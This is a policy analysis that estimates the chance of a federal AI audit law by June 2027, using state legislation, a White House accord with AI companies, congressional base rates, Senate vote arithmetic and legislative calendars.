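| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 with a compliance audit | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Lost the audit clause before the final text | Disclose the use of outside evaluators |
| New York S. 10373 | Introduced in May 2026 to add yearly verification | None unless enacted |
| California SB 53 | Enacted in 2025 without the audits that experts had recommended | Publish and follow a framework |
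| California SB 813 | Lost its legal immunity and its standards commission | None |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted with later dates and a weaker employment rule | None; auditors must register |
| Virginia SB 384 | Enacted; directs officials to study an IVO system | None |
| Utah HB 286 | Failed after a White House letter | None |

No state law requires a frontier developer to undergo an independent safety evaluation. The one audit mandate that passed, in Illinois, covers few companies, lets them choose and pay the auditor, carries modest fines and takes effect a year and a half after it was signed. California and New York had already required frameworks, so the Illinois audit added little to the largest companies' existing duties. Congress would be creating the federal framework and the audit at once, which gives opponents more to fight over.

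In New York and Utah, the weaker outcome followed opposition or pressure from the executive branch. In Illinois, Governor Pritzker supported the audit. The president can veto a federal bill, so his position is at least as important, and his policy so far relies on two voluntary arrangements.

### The June order and the September accord

The first of these arrangements is Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which asks agencies to set up voluntary reviews of new models and does not authorise compulsory licensing. Such a review could be a real safety evaluation by an independent evaluator, and might be more thorough than an Illinois audit. But six months after the order, participation is still voluntary, and a developer can decline a review or ignore its findings.

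On 29 September, Trump signed a White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A signatory that dropped its auditor would be embarrassed and might anger the president, but it would not be fined. The accord covers only the companies that signed it, whereas the Illinois law covers every company that crosses its thresholds.

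The accord has moved faster than any of the state laws. The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by the end of December, a year before the Illinois requirement begins. The hiring deadline leaves open what the auditors will examine, how much access they will get and whether the public will see their reports. An auditor could assess whether a model's safeguards work, or confirm only that the board committee exists and meets. If the companies publish the terms of these contracts, Congress will have its first detailed evidence of what the largest developers are willing to accept.

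### Do these arrangements make a federal law more likely?

The wording of the FRONTIER Act is the best evidence that state laws prepare the way for a federal one. Its compliance audit clause closely follows the one in Illinois's SB 315, including the rule on financial interests, the test of whether a developer has "substantially complied", the assessment of internal controls and the lead auditor's signature. The Illinois wording was public by 19 May. The federal sponsors' June draft had no separate compliance audit, but the bill they introduced on 23 July, 17 days after Pritzker signed SB 315, included one. The sponsors may have copied Illinois, or both bills may have drawn on a common source. Either way, Congress has a clause ready that one state has already enacted with almost no opposition.

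Illinois also gives companies a reason to want any federal law to require audits. Under section 17 of its Act, a developer can comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. The state can designate one only if it requires independent audits at least as strict as its own. A federal law that required only disclosure would leave the Illinois audit in place unless Congress also overrode state law. The accord probably could not serve as a substitute, because it is an agreement between companies and the president. But a company might be able to use the same auditor for the accord and the Illinois Act, and by mid-2027 the cost of a federal compliance audit may look small to firms already paying for one.

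On the other hand, these arrangements may make a federal law seem less urgent. DLA Piper observes that state transparency rules can have national effects because anyone can read the disclosures, and that three similar state laws arguably amount to an emerging national standard. Similarly, members of Congress from any state will be able to read the published Illinois audit reports without passing a federal law. The accord is a more immediate obstacle, since Trump can claim that he has already secured outside audits and that a statute would add only bureaucracy. Senators who would rather not oppose him could support the accord and ask for time to see whether it works.

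The first argument is probably stronger over several years. As audits are done under state law, auditors will gain experience, companies will learn what audits cost, and gaps that a federal law could fill will become clear. Little of that will happen by the end of June 2027, because the Illinois requirement won't take effect for another six months. The accord's auditors will have worked for at most half a year by then. That is long enough for supporters of voluntary audits to point to progress, but it may be too short for anyone to prove that the arrangement has failed. That could change if a company misses the December deadline, or if another serious incident occurs at a developer whose auditor had found nothing wrong.

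The state record affects the difference in probability between the broad and strict readings more than it affects the overall chance of a federal law. State legislators have required a compliance audit once and have repeatedly accepted less. If Congress passes a law by the deadline, a compliance audit is the part most likely to remain after negotiation, so the broad reading deserves a noticeably higher probability than the strict one.

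## How often and how fast Congress passes comparable laws

The Illinois audit clause went from a senator's amendment to the governor's signature in seven weeks. Congress rarely moves that fast, and most of its bills never become law. The 118th Congress (2023 and 2024) produced 274 laws, according to the National Archives' *Previous Sessions of Congress Public Law Numbers*. Members introduced nearly 19,000 bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive in the modern era*, so about 1.4 per cent became law. For 2015 and 2016, the rate was about 3.3 per cent, based on 329 laws and the 10,078 bills counted in Quorum's *Congressional Productivity Increases in 114th Congress, But Lags Behind Historical Averages* (2016).

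Different counting methods may explain part of the gap between those rates. The larger total probably includes resolutions that only express an opinion and can't become law. Definitions of success vary too. Rogers (2025) counted 274 "successful" bills among the 11,815 introduced in 2025, but many were commendations and similar measures, and that year's session produced only 72 laws.

### Why a prominent bill has better odds

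A rate of one in thirty or one in seventy understates the chance that a bill like the FRONTIER Act will pass. Members introduce many bills to make a point, without expecting them to pass, and Washington Monthly noted that nobody has a useful count of the serious attempts. Members also introduce the same idea several times, in both chambers and in successive Congresses. When a large act absorbs a smaller bill, the smaller bill counts as a failure in the statistics even though its text is now law. The Affordable Care Act absorbed several bills this way.

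A bill is much more likely to become law once it clears committee. Time put the average share of bills that do so at 9.4 per cent. Between 8 and 14 per cent of House bills passed the chamber in the three Congresses from 2011 to 2016, according to Brookings' *House Workload, 80th-113th Congresses, 1947-2014* (2017). The Center for Effective Lawmaking (2024) tracked Senate bills that cleared committee. In the 116th Congress (2019–20), 21 per cent of them became law on their own and another 10 per cent became law as part of other acts, for a total of 31 per cent. In the next Congress, the figures were 29 and 18 per cent, for a total of 47 per cent.

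Those figures are probably too high for an audit mandate. They cover every kind of bill that reached the Senate floor, including many uncontroversial ones, such as land transfers and small changes to veterans' benefits. They also cover a full two years, whereas supporters of an AI audit law have until the end of June 2027.

### Laws signed by 30 June

The counts below show how many laws Congress usually enacts in the first half of a new term. They come from official lists of signed laws: the Federal Register's *Cumulative List of Public Laws* (2008) for 2007, the National Archives' *Final Listing for the First Session, 114th Congress* for 2015, and the Archives' matching lists for 2017, 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025.

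| Year | President and Congress | Laws by 30 June | Of which cancelled an agency's rule | Laws in the full two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Bush; opposition held both chambers | 42 | 0 | 460 |
| 2015 | Obama; opposition held both chambers | 27 | 0 | 329 |
| 2017 | Trump; his party held both chambers | 43 | 15 | 442 |
| 2019 | Trump; divided Congress | 24 | 0 | 344 |
| 2021 | Biden; his party held both chambers | 24 | 3 | 362 |
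| 2023 | Biden; divided Congress | 7 | 0 | 274 |
| 2025 | Trump; his party held both chambers | 20 | 16 | 149 by 23 November 2026 |

In the six completed Congresses, presidents signed 167 of 2,211 laws, or 7.6 per cent, by 30 June of the first year. The share was lowest in the Congress that began in 2023, at 2.6 per cent, and highest in the one that began in 2017, at 9.7 per cent. Sixteen of the 20 laws in early 2025 were resolutions cancelling agency rules, which a simple majority of the Senate can pass under a special procedure. These resolutions removed duties from companies, so they are no guide to how quickly Congress can create one.

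The years that most resemble 2027 are 2007 and 2015, when the president's party held neither chamber. Congress passed an average of about 35 laws by the end of June in those two years, compared with about 24 in the other five. Opposition control evidently doesn't stop Congress from legislating, though two years are a very small sample and many of the laws were minor. Seventeen of the 42 laws passed in early 2007 only named a building or a recreation area.

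Judging by their titles and main provisions, only two of the 187 laws across all seven half-years put a new duty on private companies. These were the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, on intimate images, and a 2021 act on food allergies that required manufacturers to declare sesame on labels, which is a small burden. None of the 187 titles suggests a duty to undergo an independent examination.

A count by title misses duties that Congress puts inside larger acts, and one of these is the best precedent for 2027. In May 2007 George W. Bush signed a spending law whose title mentions troops, veterans, Hurricane Katrina and Iraq, but which also raised the federal minimum wage in steps to $7.25 an hour. Democrats had just won both chambers after campaigning on that increase, and the House passed it as a separate bill in January. It became law only when Congress attached it to war funding that Bush wanted.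 So a new Democratic majority imposed a cost on private employers within five months under a Republican president. But employers already had to pay a minimum wage, so the law only changed the amount.

All seven half-years included at least one big spending or budget law that could have carried an unrelated provision. Members have already tried to use the annual defence authorisation act for AI. In 2015 and each odd-numbered year since, the president signed that act between 25 November and 27 December. If that pattern holds, the act signed in 2027 will come too late, and only the one due this winter could become law before July 2027. The National Archives' *Public Laws* did not yet list this winter's act on 23 November.

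Congress passes many laws in the last weeks of each two-year term. The Washington Examiner counted 137 laws with two weeks of the 118th Congress left. That was half the final total, and Biden signed some of the rest as late as 6 January 2025. Late passage is more likely for bills that have already passed one chamber, and no AI audit bill has. None of the 149 laws the current Congress had enacted by 23 November has "artificial intelligence" in its title.

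### How comparable laws passed

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 is the obvious model for an audit law that follows a scandal. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, introduced an accounting reform bill the following February. The House passed it in April. A stronger version by Democratic senator Paul Sarbanes cleared committee on 18 June, though its prospects in the full Senate were uncertain. A week later the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had misstated its accounts by almost $4 billion. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 0 on 15 July, and President Bush signed the final bill on 30 July.

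The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law 166 days after Oxley introduced his bill but only 35 days after WorldCom's announcement. At the same overall pace, a bill introduced on 3 January 2027 would become law on 18 June, twelve days before the deadline. But Congress had an easier task in 2002, because public companies had needed outside financial audits since the 1930s and an auditing profession already existed. The act created a board to oversee auditors, restricted the other services they could sell to clients, and made them report on companies' internal controls. For AI, Congress would have to create the audit requirement itself and rely on a profession that barely exists.

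The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law more quickly. It requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including images made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. Ted Cruz introduced the bill with Amy Klobuchar in January 2025, and Trump signed it on 19 May, about four months later. The sponsors began the new Congress with a finished text and evidence of support because the Senate had passed an earlier version in December 2024, which then lapsed in the House. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, and the House passed it 409 to 2.

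No AI audit bill will start 2027 in that position. The FRONTIER Act has a detailed text, but neither chamber has voted on it, and its two lead sponsors now disagree about preemption. An audit mandate is also harder to pass. Few members wanted to be seen defending people who post such images, but opponents of an audit mandate have respectable arguments about cost and the shortage of competent auditors.

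The GENIUS Act is the closest precedent for a federal AI audit requirement. It regulates stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. An issuer must hold reserves to back its tokens and publish a monthly report on those reserves, which an outside accounting firm must examine. This resembles a compliance audit more than a safety evaluation, because the accountant checks the company's report against its records. The act shows that a Republican Congress and Trump will accept mandatory outside examinations in some circumstances.

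The stablecoin law passed under unusually good circumstances. Much of the industry wanted it, because federal rules would make stablecoins more respectable to banks and customers, and Trump wanted it too. House members had been working on stablecoin bills since 2022. But the Senate's first attempt to open debate failed on 8 May 2025, when Democrats who had supported the bill in committee held out for changes. The Senate passed it on 17 June and Trump signed it on 18 July, five and a half months after Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the first version of that year. An AI audit bill that followed the same calendar in 2027 would miss the 30 June deadline by 18 days.

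Two older laws passed when the president's party held neither chamber. Bush signed one of them in September 2007, letting the Food and Drug Administration order companies to study the safety of drugs already on sale. Concern had been building since 2004, when Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx. Congress could not easily delay the bill because it also renewed the fees that paid for drug reviews, which were about to expire. No comparable AI programme needs renewing by June 2027, though negotiators could attach an audit clause to an unrelated bill.

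In December 2015 Barack Obama signed a ban on plastic microbeads in soaps and toothpaste, about ten months after the bill was introduced. Almost nobody in Congress defended microbeads. Illinois had passed the first state ban in 2014, other states followed with different rules, and manufacturers came to prefer one national standard. The federal act overrode state rules that differed from it. Many supporters of federal AI audits hope to follow the same route, also starting with Illinois.

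### Bills that stalled

Congress has failed for years to pass a comprehensive privacy law, despite broad agreement that it should. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53 to 2, but the bill never reached the floor. Nancy Pelosi, then the Speaker, objected that it would protect Californians less well than their own state's law. In 2024 the Republican chair of the House committee and the Democratic chair of its Senate counterpart backed a new draft, but House leaders opposed it and the House committee cancelled its markup. The current Congress has passed a narrower law on homebuyers' privacy, the only law it has passed with "privacy" in the title.

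The committee vote in 2022 was more lopsided than any vote an AI audit bill has received in Congress. The same dispute over preemption is now holding up the FRONTIER Act. Floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum and lets states go further, would answer Pelosi's objection, but it would give companies less of what they want in return for accepting new duties.

The Kids Online Safety Act got further. It was first introduced in 2022, and in July 2024 the Senate approved it 91 to 3 as part of a larger package. House Republican leaders had doubts about its effect on free speech, and the House never voted on it. Senators reintroduced it in 2025, but no act of that name appears in the lists of laws signed by 23 November 2026. A bill with near-unanimous support in the Senate can still fail if House leaders are reluctant, although for AI audits in 2027 the Senate and the president look like greater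 obstacles than the House.

### From the counts to a range

One way to estimate the chance of an AI audit law is to multiply the rates for each stage. Suppose an audit bill has a 60 per cent chance of clearing committee in 2027 or 2028. That figure is a judgement, set well above the 9 per cent for all bills because the subject has so much attention. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's figures suggest that a bill that clears committee has about a 39 per cent chance of becoming law, taking the midpoint of the rates for two Congresses. Of the laws a Congress passes, 7.6 per cent are enacted by 30 June of its first year.

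0.60 × 0.39 × 0.076 = 0.018, or about 2 per cent.

The last figure matters most to the estimate but is the least applicable to an audit bill. It could be too low, because leaders can give a favoured bill priority, or too high, because a long and disputed bill takes more time than one naming a post office. If priority treatment gave a successful audit bill a one-in-four chance of finishing by the end of June, the overall estimate would be about 6 per cent. Having several bills under consideration raises the chance less than it might seem, because they all need the same votes and the same president's consent.

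A second method counts attempts at comparable laws. For six of the subjects above, it counts the first six months of each Congress since 2007 as an attempt if a serious proposal was already circulating when that Congress began. It excludes Sarbanes–Oxley because its sponsors wrote it in the second year of a Congress.

| Subject | Half-years that began with a serious proposal | Law by 30 June? |
|---|---|---|
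| Drug safety | 2007 | No, signed in September |
| Microbeads | 2015 | No, signed in December |
| Comprehensive privacy | 2023, 2025 | No |
| Children's online safety | 2023, 2025 | No |
| Stablecoins | 2023, 2025 | No, 18 days late in 2025 |
| Intimate images | 2025 | Yes |

One success in nine attempts is 11 per cent. With so few cases, the standard 95 per cent interval runs from below 1 per cent to almost 50. Even that range assumes the attempts were independent, which they were not, since seven of the nine took place in just two Congresses. The choice of cases also pushes the rate up. People remember the TAKE IT DOWN Act because it passed, and four of the six subjects eventually produced a law. A random sample of serious proposals to regulate companies would include many forgotten ones, and adding ten forgotten failures would cut the rate to about 5 per cent.

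Together the two methods put the chance of a qualifying law at roughly 2 to 11 per cent on the broad reading. The lower half of that range is a more plausible starting point, because the 11 per cent depends on a single success that had the president's support. The chance should be lower still on the strict reading, because none of the six subjects had produced a law by 30 June that required an independent examination of any kind. One did so 18 days later, and that law required accountants to check a company's own report.

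### The effect of a shock

The range doesn't include any effect from the events of 2026. None of the nine half-years followed a series of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, or an election in which so many voters mentioned the subject. Past rates don't measure how much that attention raises the chance of a law, and relying on Sarbanes–Oxley alone would exaggerate the effect, because it is famous as the case in which a scandal produced a law.

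Other shocks have led to much less legislation. In 2017 Equifax, a credit bureau, disclosed that hackers had taken personal data on more than 140 million Americans. The next year the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from tens of millions of Facebook users. Congress held hearings after both but still has not passed a comprehensive privacy law. The legislative response to the Hugging Face attack has also been modest so far. Trump signed 47 laws between 2 September and 23 November 2026, and none has AI in its title.

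WorldCom's collapse had such a quick effect partly because the House had already passed a bill and a Senate committee had approved a stronger one, so senators who wanted to respond had something to vote for within three weeks. A serious AI incident in May 2027 could have a similar effect if an audit bill had already reached that stage. If the bill were still waiting for its first markup, even a Congress determined to act would struggle to finish by the end of June.

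## Votes, procedure and the calendar to 30 June 2027

Congress could pass an audit law before the deadline either in the remaining weeks of the lame-duck session or in the first six months of the 120th Congress. Republicans control both chambers during the lame-duck session, and Democrats will control both in the new Congress. In either period, a bill would need sixty votes in the Senate and would have to avoid or override a veto by Trump.

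### The last weeks of the 119th Congress

Early in December the House and Senate had just over two weeks of scheduled work left, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). No AI audit bill has passed either chamber, so an audit requirement could realistically become law this winter only as part of a larger bill. One candidate is another stopgap spending law, which Congress needs because federal funding runs out after 11 December. The other is the defence authorisation act, which sets Pentagon policy for the year and which Congress also wants to pass.

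The stopgap and the defence act may end up as one bill. On 3 December John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took the first step towards a vote on a shell bill, a placeholder whose text the leaders fill in later. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*, reports that the bill would include the stopgap and possibly the defence act and a farm bill, with votes in the second week of December. The defence act would have more trouble passing alone. Senate Democrats blocked debate on it in July, and some lawmakers fear that it could fail for the first time in decades because of divisions over its cost and the war with Iran.

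This way of legislating leaves little room for a new audit clause. Party leaders negotiate the text in private, members get few chances to amend it, and the White House has to agree to it. Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, said, "We're not sending anything to the president he won't sign" (Anews, *Senate Republicans consider Iran war funding limits to avert shutdown*, 2026).

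The AI provisions most likely to become law concern hardware. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three chip export bills in the defence act. People who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said he was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. As Eastland describes them, none of the three bills requires anyone to evaluate an AI model.

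The chip bills had a head start. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act 42 to 2 in January. In November, the committee released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Lau and colleagues report that some of those buyers are now on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive added to the pressure. A year earlier, Nvidia had got a similar measure removed from the defence act with White House backing. This time, leaders of both parties want the controls, and Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips.

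No committee has backed an audit mandate with a comparable vote, and the mandate's sponsors still disagree about state laws. It also fits less naturally in a defence bill.

The House version of the defence act contains some AI provisions. One would create a programme to find and fix faults in the Pentagon's AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Another, in the version that the House Armed Services Committee approved in June, would speed up security authorisation and deployment of AI models on Pentagon platforms, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Neither would count, because the first places its duties on the Pentagon, and a developer could avoid any testing under the second by not selling to the military. The final text had not appeared by 4 December,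 so an evaluation clause could still be added, but reporters following the negotiations have not mentioned one.

A large standalone bill can still pass in these weeks if the president wants it. Senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up permits for energy and construction projects, in September. It passed the Senate 62 to 33 on 19 November and the House 249 to 176 on 1 December. Lott (2026) reports in *Trump Gets His Permitting Overhaul As 46 Democrats Cross Over* that the White House had indicated Trump would sign it. No audit bill has similar backing from the White House.

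### The votes in the 120th Congress

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, counting two independents who sit with them, and at least 260 of the 435 House seats. *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026) reported on 4 December that two House races were still undecided. Both are in Louisiana, which holds runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans are the favourites, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Republicans will have 44 Senate seats and probably 175 House seats.

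| Step | Votes needed if every member votes | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |

Stevenson gives the same Senate figures in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* but says an override would need votes from 31 House Republicans. That was correct when Democrats had 259 seats, before a Minnesota recount gave them one more.

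All these figures assume that every Democrat votes yes, which is optimistic for a bill that would regulate some of the country's richest companies and might override state laws that many Democrats support. Supporters would need one more Republican vote for each Democrat who votes no. If three Democratic senators opposed an audit bill, its supporters would need seven Republicans to end debate and 14 to override a veto. The margin for passage is wider in the House, where Democrats could lose 42 votes and still win.

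Absences affect the two Senate thresholds differently. Ending debate takes sixty votes however many senators turn up, so a supporter's absence has the same effect as a no vote. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the senators voting, so 64 votes would be enough if only 96 senators voted.

A sponsor might be able to win over four Republican senators individually, since they are only one in eleven of the party's total. Eleven are a quarter, which probably means winning over some of the party's leadership as well as the members who already favour regulation. In the House, an override would take about one Republican in six. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, up from five in early September, according to Crowell & Moring. Even if all 11 were Republicans, they would be little more than a third of the number needed for a House override.

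Philip Wallach, who studies Congress and the presidency at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, told Stevenson that coalitions large enough to override Trump no longer looked inconceivable, but he was speaking about legislation in general. Republicans are more likely to break with the president over something voters feel directly, such as the war or the cost of living, than over the terms on which an AI company hires an auditor.

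### Committees and their new chairs

A new version of the FRONTIER Act would probably go to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, as the first did. The most senior Democrat on a committee usually becomes chair when the party takes control of the House. At the start of the current Congress, the most senior Democrats were Frank Pallone of New Jersey on Energy and Commerce and Zoe Lofgren of California on Science.

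The main route through the Senate is the Commerce Committee. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), a law firm's newsletter on federal spending, names Maria Cantwell as the committee's incoming chair. She will largely decide when it marks up an AI bill and which text it starts from. Her framework focuses on reporting serious incidents, and Crowell & Moring's account of it mentions no outside audit. She could accept an audit requirement in negotiations, but supporters would have to get it added. A bill that gave the National Security Agency a testing role might also involve the Intelligence Committee, which Mark Warner may chair.

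AI safety will compete with much other business in Congress. House Democrats plan a 100-day agenda on living costs and oversight of the administration, with early votes to reverse Medicaid cuts and restore health insurance tax credits, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). The 100 days end in mid-April. Incoming committee chairs have also promised to investigate AI companies, chip exports, data centres and surveillance. Hearings on the summer's incidents could build support for an audit law, but they would also take up the time of many of the members and staff who have to write it.

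Democrats also disagree about whether AI needs its own committee. John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee to coordinate the Senate's work, because the subject is spread across several panels. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland replied on 22 November with a plan for a joint House and Senate panel. It would develop proposals that span policy areas, while the existing committees continued to work on bills that could pass soon. Kasanmascheff reports that some incoming chairs worried that another panel would complicate work they had already begun.

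Van Hollen also challenged Chuck Schumer for the Senate Democratic leadership and lost 38 to 12 on 1 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). Schumer has not taken a position on a joint panel. Leaving the bills with their current committees is the quickest route to a law by June. A new committee would need members, staff and an agreed remit before it could start work, and if it had no power to send bills to the floor, the existing committees would still have to approve them. Van Hollen's version would cause less delay than a panel that took over the subject completely. He also wants the full Senate to act faster on bills that clear committee with broad bipartisan support. That change would help an audit bill more than either new panel would.

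### Three ways to pass an audit requirement

**A standalone bill** gives its sponsors the most control over the text. But it needs its own Senate floor time and its own sixty votes, and Trump could veto it without putting anything else at risk.

**Attaching an audit clause to must-pass legislation** makes the clause harder to veto, because the president would have to reject everything else in the bill too. The best opportunity before July is probably the next government funding deadline. Negotiators are working on a three-month stopgap into late March, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits*. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, preferred an extension only until February. Cole would still like funding to run until the fiscal year ends on 30 September, which would remove the spring deadline.

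| Must-pass bill | When it falls due | Could it carry an audit requirement before July? |
|---|---|---|
| Current stopgap and defence act | December 2026 | Only through a late addition |
| Funding for the rest of fiscal 2027 | Late March, under the plan now in negotiation | Yes |
| Fiscal 2028 defence act | Usually signed in November or December | No |
| Fiscal 2028 spending | 30 September 2027 | Very unlikely |

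A second short stopgap in March could create another deadline in May or June. The federal debt limit, which Congress raised by $5 trillion in July 2025, might also require a vote in 2027, but the Treasury can usually put off the date by several months. The fiscal 2028 defence act may cause confusion because, on a schedule like this year's, members could add an audit clause next June and attract plenty of headlines months before the act could become law. The House Armed Services Committee approved this year's version on 4 June, and the House passed it on 22 July.

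The March bill resembles the 2007 war funding law that included a minimum wage increase. Trump, like George W. Bush then, wants money for an unpopular war. He has asked for nearly $70 billion to replace munitions and other stocks used against Iran. But the December negotiations are partly about that money, and if Congress provides it this month, Democrats will have less to bargain with in the spring.

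Democrats would also have to decide what to demand in return for their votes. Trump might accept one or two unwelcome provisions to keep the government open, but Democrats campaigned on health costs and the war. An audit clause would have to replace one of those demands or be mild enough for the White House to accept alongside them. The second is more plausible, and it makes a compliance audit more likely than government testing or licensed assessors.

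**Budget reconciliation** lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. Democrats could use it without any Republican votes if both chambers first adopted a budget resolution. It suits taxes and spending but not regulation. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy purpose. If the objection is valid, keeping the provision takes sixty votes.

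A requirement that AI companies hire private auditors would almost certainly violate that rule, because it would mainly move money between private firms. Fines for noncompliance would raise some revenue, but only as a by-product. Drafters could instead tax developers that release unaudited models or pay developers that agree to an audit. Either approach might satisfy the rule, but audits would still not be compulsory.

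In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the Republicans' reconciliation bill, Broadband Breakfast reports. The president can also veto a reconciliation bill, so Democrats who used one would still need Trump's consent or the same 11 Republican senators and 30 Republican representatives to override a veto.

### Counting back from 30 June

The recent permitting act shows how fast a contested bill can move once it reaches the floor. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it on 9 November and passed it ten days later, and the House accepted the Senate's text on 1 December. That took 22 days, including the Thanksgiving break.

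The dates below use that pace, with two weeks between committee approval and the first floor vote, and two working days between the final vote and presentment. They are also based on the assumptions that the Senate acts first, that the House accepts the Senate's text unchanged, and that Congress takes its usual week off around Memorial Day (31 May in 2027).

| Latest date for | President signs promptly | President neither signs nor vetoes | President vetoes and Congress overrides |
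|---|---|---|---|
| Committee approval | 13 May | 10 May | 3 May |
| First Senate floor vote | 27 May | 24 May | 17 May |
| Final vote in the House | 24 June | 15 June | 8 June |
| Presentment | 28 June | 17 June | 10 June |
| End of the president's part | Signature by 30 June | Ten days end on 29 June | Veto by 22 June |

If the president neither signs nor vetoes a bill, it must be presented to him by Thursday 17 June to become law before the question closes at 11:59 pm on 30 June. The bill becomes law at the end of the tenth day after he receives it, not counting Sundays. For a bill presented on 17 June, the tenth day is Tuesday 29 June. For a bill presented on Friday 18 June, it is 30 June, so the bill would become law at midnight, just after the question closes.

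A recess during those ten days would not necessarily kill the bill, because Congress usually holds brief formal sessions or authorises an officer to accept a veto message. After a veto on 22 June, both chambers would have just over a week to vote on an override, or less if they left early for the Independence Day holiday.

A hostile president therefore costs supporters about ten days in the calendar. He costs them far more in votes.

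The permitting act moved quickly, but it had White House support, so sponsors should not count on a committee vote in May leaving enough time. The stablecoin law, which the president also wanted, took 127 days from Senate committee approval to signature in 2025. At that speed, an audit bill would have to leave committee by 23 February to be signed by 30 June 2027. That is about seven weeks after the new Congress meets, and some committees will not have finished organising. An audit bill with no markup scheduled by mid-April would probably miss the deadline.

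To save time, a House majority can bring a bill to the floor without a committee vote, and the Senate majority leader can place one directly on the chamber's calendar. The bill would still need four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and by skipping a markup its sponsors would lose a chance to win them.

An audit clause in the March funding bill would have an earlier and stricter deadline. If funding ran out at the end of March, leaders would probably need an agreed text by the middle of the month. That would give the sponsors about ten weeks from the start of the new Congress to settle who does the audits, what they cover and which state laws stay in force.

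## Who supports and who opposes a federal audit mandate

Many of the people who would have to settle those terms already accept outside audits in some form. Trump has signed an accord that includes them, OpenAI has backed a legal requirement, and members of both parties have sponsored bills to create one. They disagree about whether the law should compel audits and what should happen to state laws, so people who favour audits have often opposed particular bills that would require them.

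### The president

Trump has objected to AI regulation in general more than to audits. In mid-September he said the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). He accepts outside audits if the companies arrange them. "They're going to be policing each other," he told reporters on 29 September, the day he signed the accord (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

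Accounts differ on whether the accord could lead to binding rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force, whereas Duball concluded that the country would stick to self-regulation. Later events fit Duball's account better. On 3 December the White House announced dates by which the companies would hire auditors, adopt minimum internal standards and have a board committee review their compliance. Reuters' summary of the announcement mentions no plan for legislation. If the administration did make the accord binding, it might do so by executive order or regulation, neither of which would count.

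The legislative framework that the White House published on 20 March 2026 is the closest thing to a statement of what AI law Trump would sign. In it, the White House sought a "minimally burdensome national standard", Broadband Breakfast reported. The Associated Press's list of its subjects includes child protection and electricity costs, but not catastrophic risk or audits. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA welcomed the framework that day. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

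Part of that framework has since become law with Democratic votes. The permitting act that Trump signed on 3 December requires new data centres to plan to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply. The Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports that he said at the signing that "maybe the word bipartisan is the most important thing" and thanked two Democratic senators by name. This is the best sign since the election that he will sign an AI-related bill that Democrats helped to write. But an audit mandate would add an obstacle for industry, whereas this act mostly removes them, including for companies that want to build data centres.

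Press accounts since the election do not report the president promising to sign an audit bill or threatening to veto one. His record suggests he would object least to a compliance audit he could present as an extension of his own accord. A licensing system, or a power to hold back new models, would be much harder to reconcile with his June order, which ruled out compulsory licensing.

### Democratic leaders

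Democrats broadly agree that the largest developers should face binding rules, but they do not support every bill that includes an audit. DLA Piper noted that the House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed Trahan and Obernolte's draft within hours of its release in June.

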